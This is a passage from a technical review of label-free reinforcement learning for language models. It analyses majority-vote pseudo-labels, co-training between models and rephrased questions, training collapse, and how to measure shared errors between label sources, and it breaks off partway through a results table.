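Yang and colleagues emphasize that exchanging labels enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right. Self-voting requires p_A and p_B to both exceed 1/2, while exchanging labels only requires their sum to exceed 1. But the set from which both end up wrong grows by the same amount. If every pair (p_A, p_B) were equally likely, self-voting would leave both models right a quarter of the time, both wrong a quarter of the time, and one right and one wrong half the time. Exchanging labels would leave both right half the time and both wrong half the time, so average accuracy would be 50% with either method.

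The gain depends entirely on the questions where the models start on opposite sides of 1/2. Self-voting leaves one of the two models right on each such question, while exchanged labels leave either both right or neither. The change in average accuracy is therefore

½ × (share of questions with opposite leanings and a sum above 1 − share with opposite leanings and a sum below 1)

Yang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two models whose accuracies start at (0.9, 0.2) on half the questions and (0.2, 0.9) on the other half, so each averages 55%. Self-voting would take both to 50%, and exchanged labels would take both to 100%. An example where exchanged labels do worse than self-voting is just as easy to construct. If the models start at (0.6, 0.3) on half the questions and (0.3, 0.6) on the other half, each averages 45%. Self-voting would again take both to 50%, but exchanged labels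 would take both to 0%.

Exchanging labels helps when models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and it does harm when one model is confidently wrong and another is right but unsure. Average accuracy across a data set doesn't show which case is more common. Harm is most likely on hard questions, where Liao and colleagues found that wrong majorities are most common.

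The theorem also assumes that both models have the same learning rate. If the rates differ, the same argument applies with each model's F divided by its own learning rate, which moves the boundary in favour of the model that learns more slowly. If A does not learn at all, B always ends up with A's majority answer, even if B started out almost certain of a different one.

### A slow teacher starts on the learner's side

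Yang and colleagues do not analyse a slow teacher, so the derivation here is an extension of their equations. Let p_S be the learner's probability of a correct rollout and p_T the teacher's. The learner follows

dp_S/dt = q(p_S) × φ(p_T)

The teacher's weights are a running average of the learner's, and the derivation assumes the same is true of its log-odds. This is reasonable while the weights change little.

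The teacher starts as an exact copy of the learner, so p_T equals p_S. Suppose both are 0.4. The teacher's vote favours the wrong answer, so the learner's log-odds fall. The teacher's log-odds are an average of the learner's past values, which never exceed the starting value, so p_T can never rise above 0.4. The teacher's vote therefore keeps favouring the wrong answer, and the learner moves towards 0. By the same reasoning, a learner that starts above 1/2 moves towards 1. A slow teacher thus leaves the dividing line at 1/2, as with self-voting, and cannot reverse a wrong majority on a single question.

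It can slow the wrong majority down, though whether it does depends on the lag. The table gives the time a learner needs to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 with three rollouts per group and a learning rate of 1.

| Source of the label | Time to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| The learner's own group | 15.5 |
| The learner's current weights, with a fresh group | 11.6 |
| A teacher frozen at the starting weights | 27.8 |

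Taking the label from a fresh group of the same model's answers makes matters worse, because the learner moves faster towards whichever answer it already favours. Under self-voting, a unanimous group produces no update. When a separate group supplies the label, its unanimous vote can still update the learner when the learner's own group is split. A real slow teacher falls between the last two rows, so it delays a wrong majority only if its lag is long enough.

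The lag also delays correct majorities. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares the update from majority-vote labels with the update an answer key would produce from the same rollouts. After 20 steps of self-voting on Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers relabelled the model's rollouts with the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were correct on 33% of questions, nearly as many as the current labels' 35%, but they produced 63% of the answer-key update, while the current labels produced 98%. An untrained model is the extreme case of a slow teacher, and a teacher that keeps updating should lose less.

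A slow teacher can raise accuracy only through something outside the single question. Practice on other questions may improve the learner on this one. A long lag weakens the push towards the wrong answer and gives that improvement more time to happen, though the label becomes correct only once the teacher's chance of answering correctly has also passed 1/2. Alternatively, the teacher's votes may still favor the old answers while the learner drifts towards a shortcut, such as putting "1" in every box.

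### Two phrasings and one set of weights

The two-model equations almost apply when one model answers two phrasings of a question and the vote on each phrasing labels the other. Let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities of a correct rollout on the two phrasings. In the equations, p_1 changes only through updates on the first phrasing, but here the phrasings share weights, so an update on either one changes both probabilities.

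Yang and colleagues do not work out this case either, but their formulas show what sharing weights does. For a model that is right 90% of the time on one wording and 20% on the other, with three rollouts per group, the labels lower the log-odds on the first wording by 0.10η per update and raise those on the second by 0.21η. If every update moved both log-odds equally, both would rise by 0.11η. The combined push is upwards when p_1 + p_2 exceeds 1 and downwards when it is below 1, so sharing weights does not move the dividing line.

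The harm comes from the starting values of p. The same weights will usually give similar values for two wordings of one question. If these are 0.4 and 0.42, for example, both votes are wrong and rewording changes nothing. The two values can fall on opposite sides of 1/2 only if the mistake depends on the wording.

The theorem needs the two groups of rollouts to be independent only in the sense that they are sampled separately given the current models, so the models can share weights, or a single model can produce both groups. The co-training guarantees need a stronger independence, across questions, which shared weights undermine.

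### Many answers and large steps

The equations treat all wrong answers as the same answer, which makes the labels look worse than they are. A correct answer with a probability above 1/2 is always the model's most likely answer, but one with a probability of 0.4 can be too if the wrong answers are spread out. If two models each give the correct answer, 142, on 40% of rollouts and spread the rest over many different numbers, they will mostly give each other correct labels, even though 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 1.

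Merging the equations also hides what happens when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose B's vote picks 43. If none of A's eight rollouts ends in 43, they all earn zero and the question doesn't change A. The merged equations would instead count B's label as support for A's mistake. If one of the eight does end in 43, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the update strongly promotes an answer that A rarely gave. Different mistakes are therefore safer only if each model rarely makes the other's mistakes.

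The equations also describe the average effect of very small steps. Real training takes larger steps and relies on a few noisy votes, so the dividing lines are less sharp. A model that is right on 55% of its rollouts gets a correct label from a vote of eight only 61% of the time. (Yang and colleagues show that, with ties broken at random, eight votes are exactly as reliable as seven.) A few wrong labels early in training could push such a model's accuracy below 1/2.

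Under the theorem, both models end up right even from (0.99, 0.02), where B has almost lost the correct answer. But the theorem describes only the average path, and a training run may be too short to get there. With eight rollouts, B would produce at least one correct answer in only about 15% of its groups, and in the other groups A's correct label would give B nothing to reinforce.

### Why the number of questions matters

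Treating each question separately is by far the largest simplification. On a single question, self-voting can only strengthen the answer a model already prefers. This treatment cannot explain why a collapsed model gives the same answer to every question, or why training set size matters. He and colleagues found that training was stable on 128 questions or fewer but collapsed on 512 or more.

Ye and colleagues blamed the identical answers on weights that all questions share. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, puts such sharing into equations, which also explain the effect of the training set's size. In his simplified model there are N questions, each with two possible answers, "+" and "−", and the log-odds of "+" on question i are

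z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i belongs to that question alone. The parameter v belongs to all of them, and λ sets how strongly it affects each one. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for a certain number or a certain answer format. Under self-voting, the log-odds change on average by

dz_i/dt = (η/N) × F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions)

Here F(z) is the pull of a question towards its own majority answer, not the F in the two-model proof. With three rollouts it is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), as in the self-voting equation apart from a constant.

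Each question's own parameter receives a signal only when that question comes up, which is why the first term has a factor of 1/N. The shared parameter receives a signal from every question. If half the questions favour "+" and half favour "−", these signals cancel. If chance then shifts all the questions slightly towards "+", the "+" questions give a stronger signal than the "−" questions while most questions are undecided, with p between 0.21 and 0.79, and the shift grows. Once the questions are more decided than that, the shift shrinks.

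The outcome depends on how much the shared shift grows before the model becomes confident enough in its answer to each question to end the unstable period. With more questions, the model settles on each answer more slowly, so the shift has more time to grow. If the shift grows large enough, it flips the answers to questions where the model favoured the other answer, and the model answers "+" to everything.

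Ding simulated this with λ = 0.1. Each question started with a probability of 0.62 on its preferred answer, and that answer was correct for 80% of the questions. The critical number of questions was about 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% well below that number, but well above it, accuracy fell to 50% while the reward rose to 0.999. Halving the coupling raised the critical number more than fourfold, but a sixteenfold increase in batch size only roughly doubled it. When every question started above 0.79, no preferred answer changed, even in runs ten times as long. That fits the milder decline that Ye and colleagues saw with a stronger starting model.

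These results held under several changes to the setup. GRPO gave almost the same critical number as a simpler algorithm, and models with three to six possible answers behaved much like those with two. Adam, the kind of optimizer used in most language-model training, raised the critical number about ninefold. Very large steps on the shared parameter made every run collapse, but the small-step equations are not reliable for steps of that size.

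Ding then trained a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. With one starting network, none of six self-voting runs collapsed on 16 questions, and all six did on 512 or more. He also built a version that runs on the digits as given and with the two halves swapped, then subtracts one output from the other, so any shift shared by all answers cancels out. This version collapsed in 0 of 168 runs. When he added back a strong shared bias, it collapsed in 335 of 336. This is direct evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse, at least in a small network.

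His attempt to forecast which networks would collapse was less successful. Predictions from measurements on the starting network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have matched in 73%. One important reason is that the coupling changes as the network learns. He tested no pretrained language model.

A remedy that only prevents identical answers can also mislead. Ding added a bonus for keeping "+" and "−" equally common across the batch, and a strong enough bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. But accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the sums. Counting the different answers across a batch is a useful check for ordinary self-voting, but it would miss this kind of failure.

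### When wrong labels cancel

Training on some questions can also improve the model's answers to others. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own labels account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions account for the rest. In the first batch of their run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of those.

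Wrong labels do little damage in such a batch if they push the model in unrelated directions, because their effects mostly cancel while those of correct labels add up. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting an answer key for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they reversed about 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update kept its original direction. When they reversed the same share by a rule, penalizing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine between the corrupted and original updates fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). At about 31%, the rule produced an update that pointed slightly against the correct direction, while random reversals still left the direction unchanged.

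Some of their model's wrong majority answers also became correct during training, which the single-question equations rule out. Of 134 hard test questions outside the training set, 66 started with a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps of self-voting, 13 of those 66 had a correct one, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. He and colleagues saw a similar effect on a tiny scale. They trained a model on six questions, one at a time, with a reward that mostly favoured wrong answers, and it still learned to answer two other questions correctly. These two were favourable cases, because the model had also gone from wrong to right on both when trained on them directly.

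Over the nine training steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors from self-voting cancelled slightly less than unrelated errors would, so they had a small component in common. According to Ding's equations, a small common error that does no harm over 20 steps would grow over a longer run. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas He and colleagues saw collapse at around 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings. Answer-key training was already ahead by step 20. The model's majority vote over 64 rollouts started at 74.7% on MATH-500 and reached 84.5% with the key and 77.2% with self-voting.

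### What a second source does to a shared drift

Ding analyses only self-voting, but combining his model with the equations of Yang and colleagues gives a prediction for other label sources. Suppose that the learner's answers have all shifted slightly towards "+", and the source's answers have not. Questions labelled "+" are then closer to settled and push the learner less, while those labelled "−" are less settled and push it back harder, so the shift shrinks.

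If the source has shifted too, its votes move towards "+" and reinforce the learner's drift. With three rollouts and questions that start at 0.62, the learner's shift grows once the source shares more than about 13% of it. This figure comes from the equations and not from an experiment, but it separates the label sources clearly:

- Two phrasings answered by one model share the whole shift, because a general preference for "+" affects both wordings. Rewording should give little protection against this kind of collapse.
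- A slow teacher picks up the shift gradually. If the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the learner at each step, and the learner suddenly jumps and stays there, the teacher takes about 14 steps to share 13% of the jump. It can resist a brief lurch, but it will follow a persistent drift.
- A separately trained model has its own shared parameters, so it has no reason to drift in the same direction at first. But each model's labels pull the other towards its own drift, and whatever drift they have in common still grows while the questions are undecided.
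- A program's arithmetic does not drift at all. If the learner writes the code, though, the learner's drift can enter through the code.

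## Measuring how many mistakes two sources share

A second source can teach the learner something only on questions that the source gets right and the learner gets wrong. It does the most damage on questions where both give the same wrong answer. Before training starts, a trainer can estimate how common each case is by testing both on a few hundred questions with known answers. These questions should match the unlabelled training questions as closely as possible in subject and difficulty, and the trainer can reuse them later to check for collapse.

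### Sorting questions into four cells

Both sources answer every question, and a program compares the answers with the key. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on which sources answered it correctly. Yang and colleagues did this with 500 problems from the three hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model made one attempt per problem. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B before any reinforcement learning.

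| | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen right | 42.0% | about 23% |
| Qwen wrong | about 6% | 28.6% |

The paper reports only the total for the two cells where only one model is right, which is 29.4%. The split between them is an estimate based on Qwen's accuracy of about 65%, which the paper's other figures imply.

They compute four measures from these cells:

- Complementarity is the share of questions on which exactly one source is right, here 29.4%.
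- Oracle accuracy is the share on which at least one source is right, here 71.4%. Someone who always knew which source to trust would get this score.
- Wrong-agreement is the share on which both sources are wrong and give the same answer, here 1.8%. It is part of the 28.6% where both are wrong.
- Cohen's kappa compares how often the sources succeed or fail together with how often they would do so if their errors were independent.

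Kappa has a simple form in terms of complementarity:

kappa = 1 − (complementarity / complementarity expected from independent errors)

If Qwen is right 65% of the time and Llama 48%, and their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.48, or about 50.6%, of questions. The measured share is 29.4%, which gives a kappa of 0.42. Kappa is 0 when the errors look independent and 1 when the two models always fail on the same questions.

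Kappa considers only whether each answer is right, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that counts them as disagreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models with accuracies a and b on questions with k options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). The second term covers two wrong models that happen to pick the same wrong option. Open-ended mathematics has so many possible wrong answers that this term almost disappears. On that assumption, CAPA is 0.18 for Qwen with Llama and 0.32 for Qwen with a second attempt of its own. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, but it also works with final answers alone.)

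Because pseudo-labels usually come from votes, a trainer should fill the cells with each source's majority answer rather than the single attempts Yang and colleagues used. Two attempts by one model can differ by chance, and voting removes most of that variation. For reworded questions, the trainer should take a separate vote on each version. The check is uninformative for a slow teacher until training has made it differ from the learner.

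### Pairs of models before training

Yang and colleagues measured twelve pairs, including models paired with themselves. The table below shows six of them. The last two columns follow from the published figures, because the share of questions that both models get right is oracle accuracy minus complementarity.

| Pair | Kappa | Complementarity | Wrong-agreement | Same answer | Agreed answers that are right |
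|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini | 0.31 | 32.8% | 3.0% | 23.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 31.2% | 2.4% | 34.2% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 29.4% | 1.8% | 43.8% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 0.51 | 24.2% | 3.8% | 49.4% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and itself | 0.56 | 22.0% | 4.4% | 45.0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and itself | 0.58 | 19.0% | 5.2% | 60.8% | 91% |

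The first three pairs combine models from different families. All five such pairs in the full set had a kappa of at most 0.42 and complementarity of at least 29.4%. The other seven pairs, which combine models from the same family or a model with itself, had a kappa of at least 0.51 and complementarity of at most 24.6%.

The two extremes among the pairs that include Qwen2.5-7B show how this affects labels. When it is paired with Llama-3.1-8B, both models are right on 42.0% of questions and share a wrong answer on 1.8%, so an agreed answer is right about 96% of the time (42.0/43.8). When it is paired with itself, both answers are right on 55.6% of questions and share the same mistake on 5.2%, so an agreed answer is right about 91% of the time. Agreed answers from the more independent pair are wrong about half as often, but that pair agrees on fewer questions.

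These differences come from only a few questions. A wrong-agreement rate of 1.8% is 9 problems out of 500, and 5.2% is 26. The gap between 96% and 91% is about two standard errors, so it could be partly chance. A test with 200 questions might produce only three or four shared wrong answers, too few to choose between two partners. Complementarity is easier to estimate, with a margin of error of about four percentage points at 500 questions.

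Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini have the lowest kappa in the table, meaning their errors are the most independent, but their agreed answers are right only 87% of the time, less often than when Qwen2.5-7B agrees with itself. Both models are weak. They are both right on only 20.2% of questions, so the 3.0% where they share a wrong answer makes up a large part of their agreement. They also have the lowest oracle accuracy of the twelve pairs, at 53.0%.

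### Why disagreement is not a goal in itself

Suppose the partner for Qwen2.5-7B is a program that prints random numbers. Exactly one of the two is right on about 65% of questions, so their complementarity is far higher than that of any pair in the table. Kappa is 0 and wrong-agreement is close to 0. The program almost never provides a correct answer that Qwen lacks, yet all three figures look ideal. Only oracle accuracy reveals the problem, because it stays at about 65%, which is Qwen's own accuracy.

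The value of a partner depends on which model is learning. A learner can gain on questions that only the source gets right and lose on questions that only the learner gets right. When Qwen2.5-7B learns from Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of such questions are about 6% and 23%. When Llama learns from Qwen, the shares are reversed. Complementarity is the sum of the two shares, so it is the same whichever model is learning.

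The 23% is too high as an estimate of the danger to Qwen, because a wrong label has no effect when it matches none of Qwen's rollouts. Qwen2.5-7B improved when the two models trained together.

Goel and colleagues found a similar balance in a simpler kind of training, where they fine-tuned stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model gained more when its errors differed more from the weaker model's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35. So different errors seem to help, but much of the raw correlation reflects the gap in ability between the models.

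### How overlap changes during training

Yang and colleagues also tracked how often the two models' majority votes matched while each model labelled the other's answers. Under self-voting the match rate is always 100%, since the label and the vote are the same. The table gives the average across four learners at the end of training.

| Source of the label | Final agreement |
|---|---|
| The model's own vote | 100% |
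| A separately trained model from the same family | 79.8% |
| A model from a different family | 68.4% |
| A different family, with one model reading reworded questions | 60.4% |

Models from the same family quickly reached high agreement, while models from different families kept disagreeing on more questions. Runs with lower final agreement tended to have larger gains over self-voting, with a correlation of 0.88 across twelve runs (three settings for each of the four learners).

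This correlation is across settings within each learner, so it shows that a learner tended to gain more in the settings where it ended up agreeing less with its partner. Low agreement may not have caused the gain, because the settings also changed the partner's pretraining and the wording of the questions, either of which could help in other ways. Final agreement is also known only after training, so it can't replace the check beforehand.

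Agreement should rise somewhat when training succeeds, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. A trainer who has labelled questions should also track wrong-agreement, which should stay flat or fall. In one run with two models that read both images and text, Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the exchanged labels rose steadily while agreement stayed well below 100%.

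Reinforcement learning by itself does not seem to make models' errors more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models as judges that pick the better of two responses. They trained three small models separately with GRPO and used each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.174 to 0.153. Judging is a different task from mathematics, but the result suggests the growing agreement in Co-RL comes largely from the exchange of labels.

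### Shared errors in larger samples

Twelve pairs of small models on one set of mathematics problems are weak evidence about models in general. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 349 models on a HuggingFace multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 models on another, Stanford's HELM. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

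When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on HuggingFace matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. A Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

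Open-ended mathematics looks much safer by this measure than multiple-choice tests, which limit the number of possible mistakes and include wrong options chosen to look plausible. In the data from Yang and colleagues, models from different families gave the same wrong answer on only 6% to 11% of the open-ended questions that both got wrong. A model paired with itself did so on 8% to 20%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared both formats using one panel of four models from different companies and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 4.0% of olympiad problems, 3.0% of GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. No vote or agreement score can detect these errors, because all four models agree. Liu's science figures need some caution, because the panel's majority answer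 was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, which is low for models of this strength.

In some subjects, models share many misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On questions where the models share a misconception, label-free training would often reinforce it, whichever model's answer served as the label.

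Removing the answer options reduces matching errors but also eliminates lucky guesses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, put 79 GPQA questions to a large pool of models with and without the options. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. On such questions, no choice of partner model can provide a correct label, though the models may give different wrong answers, which would do less harm than matching ones.

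Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems tested. That figure is probably too high, because the best single model scored only 83.6%, while Liu's panel reached 95.6% on the full set. Strict grading or short output limits could explain part of the gap.

Chen also proves that with three or more sources, pairwise figures are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. Two groups of models can have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations but different rates of joint failure. A trainer who takes labels from several models therefore has to count the questions on which all of them are wrong, and those on which they give the same wrong answer.

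### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Several studies find that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of the benchmarks they used. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a regression. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 13.5 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added 2.2 points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, accuracy mattered less (about 5 points) than a shared company (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6).

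Newer models show the trend too. Hossain and colleagues used GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average was 0.20 for five small open-weight models that were about 66% accurate.

Correlated errors can make agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose two judges are each right 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, a verdict they agreed on would be wrong about 0.75% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong about 5.1% of the time, nearly seven times as often. For two judges with the open-weight averages, the figure rises only from 21% to 25%. The stronger pair's agreement is still much better evidence, but correlation raises its error rate by a much larger factor.

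The evidence doesn't support the explanation that strong models share mistakes mainly because they fail only on the hardest questions, where every model fails. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the open-weight judges' errors, the average correlation among the strong judges on this data set went from 0.465 to 0.467 (this average includes three Gemini models from Google). Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also make every accurate model appear to make the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on estimation questions, found that removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error by about 5%, so bad keys were not the main cause there.

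The trend looks stronger or weaker depending on how chance agreement is defined. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the excess agreement between models changes with the baseline and with the models and questions sampled. Some baselines count a tempting wrong option as part of chance because most models choose it. That is sensible when comparing pairs of models, but a wrong label does just as much harm in training when the mistake is widely shared. The raw wrong-agreement figure is therefore the better measure of label quality.

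### Choosing a partner

Results are mixed on whether models from the same family share more mistakes than models from different families. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of benchmarks, and a much smaller gap on MMLU-Pro (0.40 and 0.38). *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them for 17 models that answer questions about images. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between strong judges from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba.

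How many mistakes two models share may depend more on their relative ability than on their family. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between strong and open-weight judges, far lower than within either group. But a second model of very different ability is also likely to be much weaker. When Chen took a majority vote within every trio drawn from 15 models, the vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro. When the models had similar accuracy, combining different ones beat repeated samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

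It is therefore sensible to choose a partner that is about as accurate as the learner but fails on different questions. The developer's name is only a rough guide to whether a model fits that description. Measuring every candidate takes a lot of computing, so a first filter that needs less would be useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested one that needs no answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file compressor could shrink two models' responses together, which works better when the responses share many patterns.

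After a correction for chance, the pairs least alike on this measure shared about half as many errors on other benchmarks as the pairs most alike (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity in the meaning of the responses barely predicted shared errors (0.139 against 0.141). The measure's link to shared errors is modest for any single pair, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after controlling for accuracy and meaning. The measure could shorten a list of candidates, but the trainer would still need labelled questions to choose among those left.

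## Rewarding agreement across rephrased questions

A trainer without a suitable second model can ask the model being trained the same question in different words. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Co-rewarding-I, and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### The procedure

Co-rewarding-I has five steps, and only the first happens before training:

1. Another model rewrites every question in the training set, changing the words and the setting but not the answer.
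2. The learner produces eight rollouts on the original question and eight on the rewritten one.
3. A program takes a majority vote within each group of eight.
4. Each rollout on the original question earns 1 if its answer matches the vote on the rewritten question, and 0 otherwise. Rollouts on the rewritten question earn their reward in the same way from the vote on the original.
5. GRPO computes advantages separately within each group, and the update adds the two groups' contributions together.

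The method is a form of decoupling, but the same weights produce both groups. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels remain partly tied to the model being trained. Every rollout is both a vote and a training example, so the method needs no extra rollouts to produce labels.

### A pair whose votes differ

When the two votes agree, the update is the same as if each group had used its own vote, so the method differs from self-voting only on pairs whose votes differ.

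Suppose the rewritten fraction question describes a ribbon 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) metres long, and asks the reader to write the length in lowest terms and add the top number to the bottom one. This wording spells out the addition, so fewer rollouts stop at the numerator. Five of the eight end in 142, two in 109 and one in 43. The rollouts on the original question are unchanged, with 109 in the majority. The table compares the advantages when each group uses its own vote with those when the groups exchange votes.

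| Version | Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with own vote | Advantage with exchanged votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 142 (correct) | 3 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| Original | 109 | 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Original | 43 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.77 |
| Rewritten | 142 (correct) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Rewritten | 109 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| Rewritten | 43 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The exchange corrects the label on the original question but makes the label on the rewritten one wrong. One of the two labels is right either way, so the exchange cannot raise the share of correct labels at any step. It also hardly changes the total push towards 142, since the advantages of the eight correct rollouts add up to +0.87 when each question uses its own votes and +0.99 when the votes are exchanged.

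Exchanging votes makes a large difference when the model is certain about one version. If all eight rollouts on the rewritten question end in 142, a wrong label has no effect on them, because none matches it and every reward is 0. If each version used its own votes, the total push towards 142 would be −3.00, all from the original question. With exchanged votes, it would be +3.87.

The reverse case does just as much harm. If all eight rollouts on the original question end in 109 and the rewritten question still has five correct rollouts, exchanging the votes changes the push from +3.87 to −2.89. As with two models that label each other, the version on which the model is more certain determines the outcome.

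### Rewriting the questions

The rewriting happens only once, so it is practical to use a large model for it. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters as the largest model they trained. They instructed it to change the wording and the real-world scenario while keeping the same mathematical logic and final answer, and not to copy phrases or sentence structures from the original.

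In one of their examples, Sam is hired for 20 days, earns $60 for each day he works and loses $30 for each day he does not. He ends up with $660, and the problem is to find how many days he did not work. In the rewritten version, a contractor has a 20-day job, earns $60 for each day the work is on time, pays a fine of $30 for each day of delay, and receives $660 in total. Both versions give 60(20 − d) − 30d = 660, where d is the number of days not worked or delayed, so d is 6.

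If the rewriting model had left out the fine, the equation would be 60(20 − d) = 660, and d would be 9. A learner that solves both versions perfectly would then give the original question the label 9. If all eight rollouts on the original end in 6, the bad label has no effect. But if one of them ignores the deduction and ends in 9, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven correct rollouts get −0.38 each. The faulty rewrite thus reinforces the misreading it contains on questions where the learner already makes that mistake some of the time.

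If such faults are rare and unrelated to each other, their effects should mostly cancel, as random label errors did in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. Consistent faults are more dangerous. For example, a rewriting model that often drops conditions would train the learner to ignore them.

Zhang and colleagues rewrote the 7,500 MATH training questions with models of three sizes, and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rewrites. The last row shows self-voting on the original questions for comparison.

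| Rewriting model | Successful rewrites | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.97% | 81.2 | 93.70 | 51.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.69% | 79.2 | 92.72 | 51.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.47% | 78.2 | 87.41 | 49.25 |
| None (self-voting) | – | 79.8 | 89.76 | 49.09 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates a moderately weaker rewriting model. That is fair for GSM8K and AMC, but on MATH-500 the learner was already slightly behind plain self-voting with the 8B model's rewrites. With the 1.7B model's rewrites, it fell behind on both MATH-500 and GSM8K. They attribute this mainly to having less training data, since only 2,060 questions had a usable rewrite. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of lower quality in the remaining rewrites.

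The success rate probably overstates how many rewrites kept the original answer. The instruction requires a strict output format, and the paper doesn't describe solving the rewritten questions to check them, so the figure may only measure how many rewrites a program could extract.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a study of question answering from retrieved documents, tests more directly whether paraphrasing preserves meaning. Llama-3.1-70B paraphrased factual questions, and a smaller model answered both versions. The smaller model scored 37.0% on the originals, 36.4% on paraphrases written with the correct answer in the prompt, and 27.4% on paraphrases written without it. One paraphrase changed a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background.

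This task is harder in label-free training because there is no correct answer to put in the prompt. It may be easier for mathematics questions, since their numbers constrain the answer more tightly than the words of a factual question do.

### Results on MATH

Zhang and colleagues compared Co-rewarding-I with answer-key training and with three self-voting controls. One control trained on the original questions, one on the rewritten questions, and one on both sets pooled. The pooled control differs from Co-rewarding-I only in that each version of a question kept the label from its own vote, whereas Co-rewarding-I exchanges labels between the two versions.

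| Training on MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base: MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.82 | 20.93 | 39.2 | 65.73 | 10.54 |
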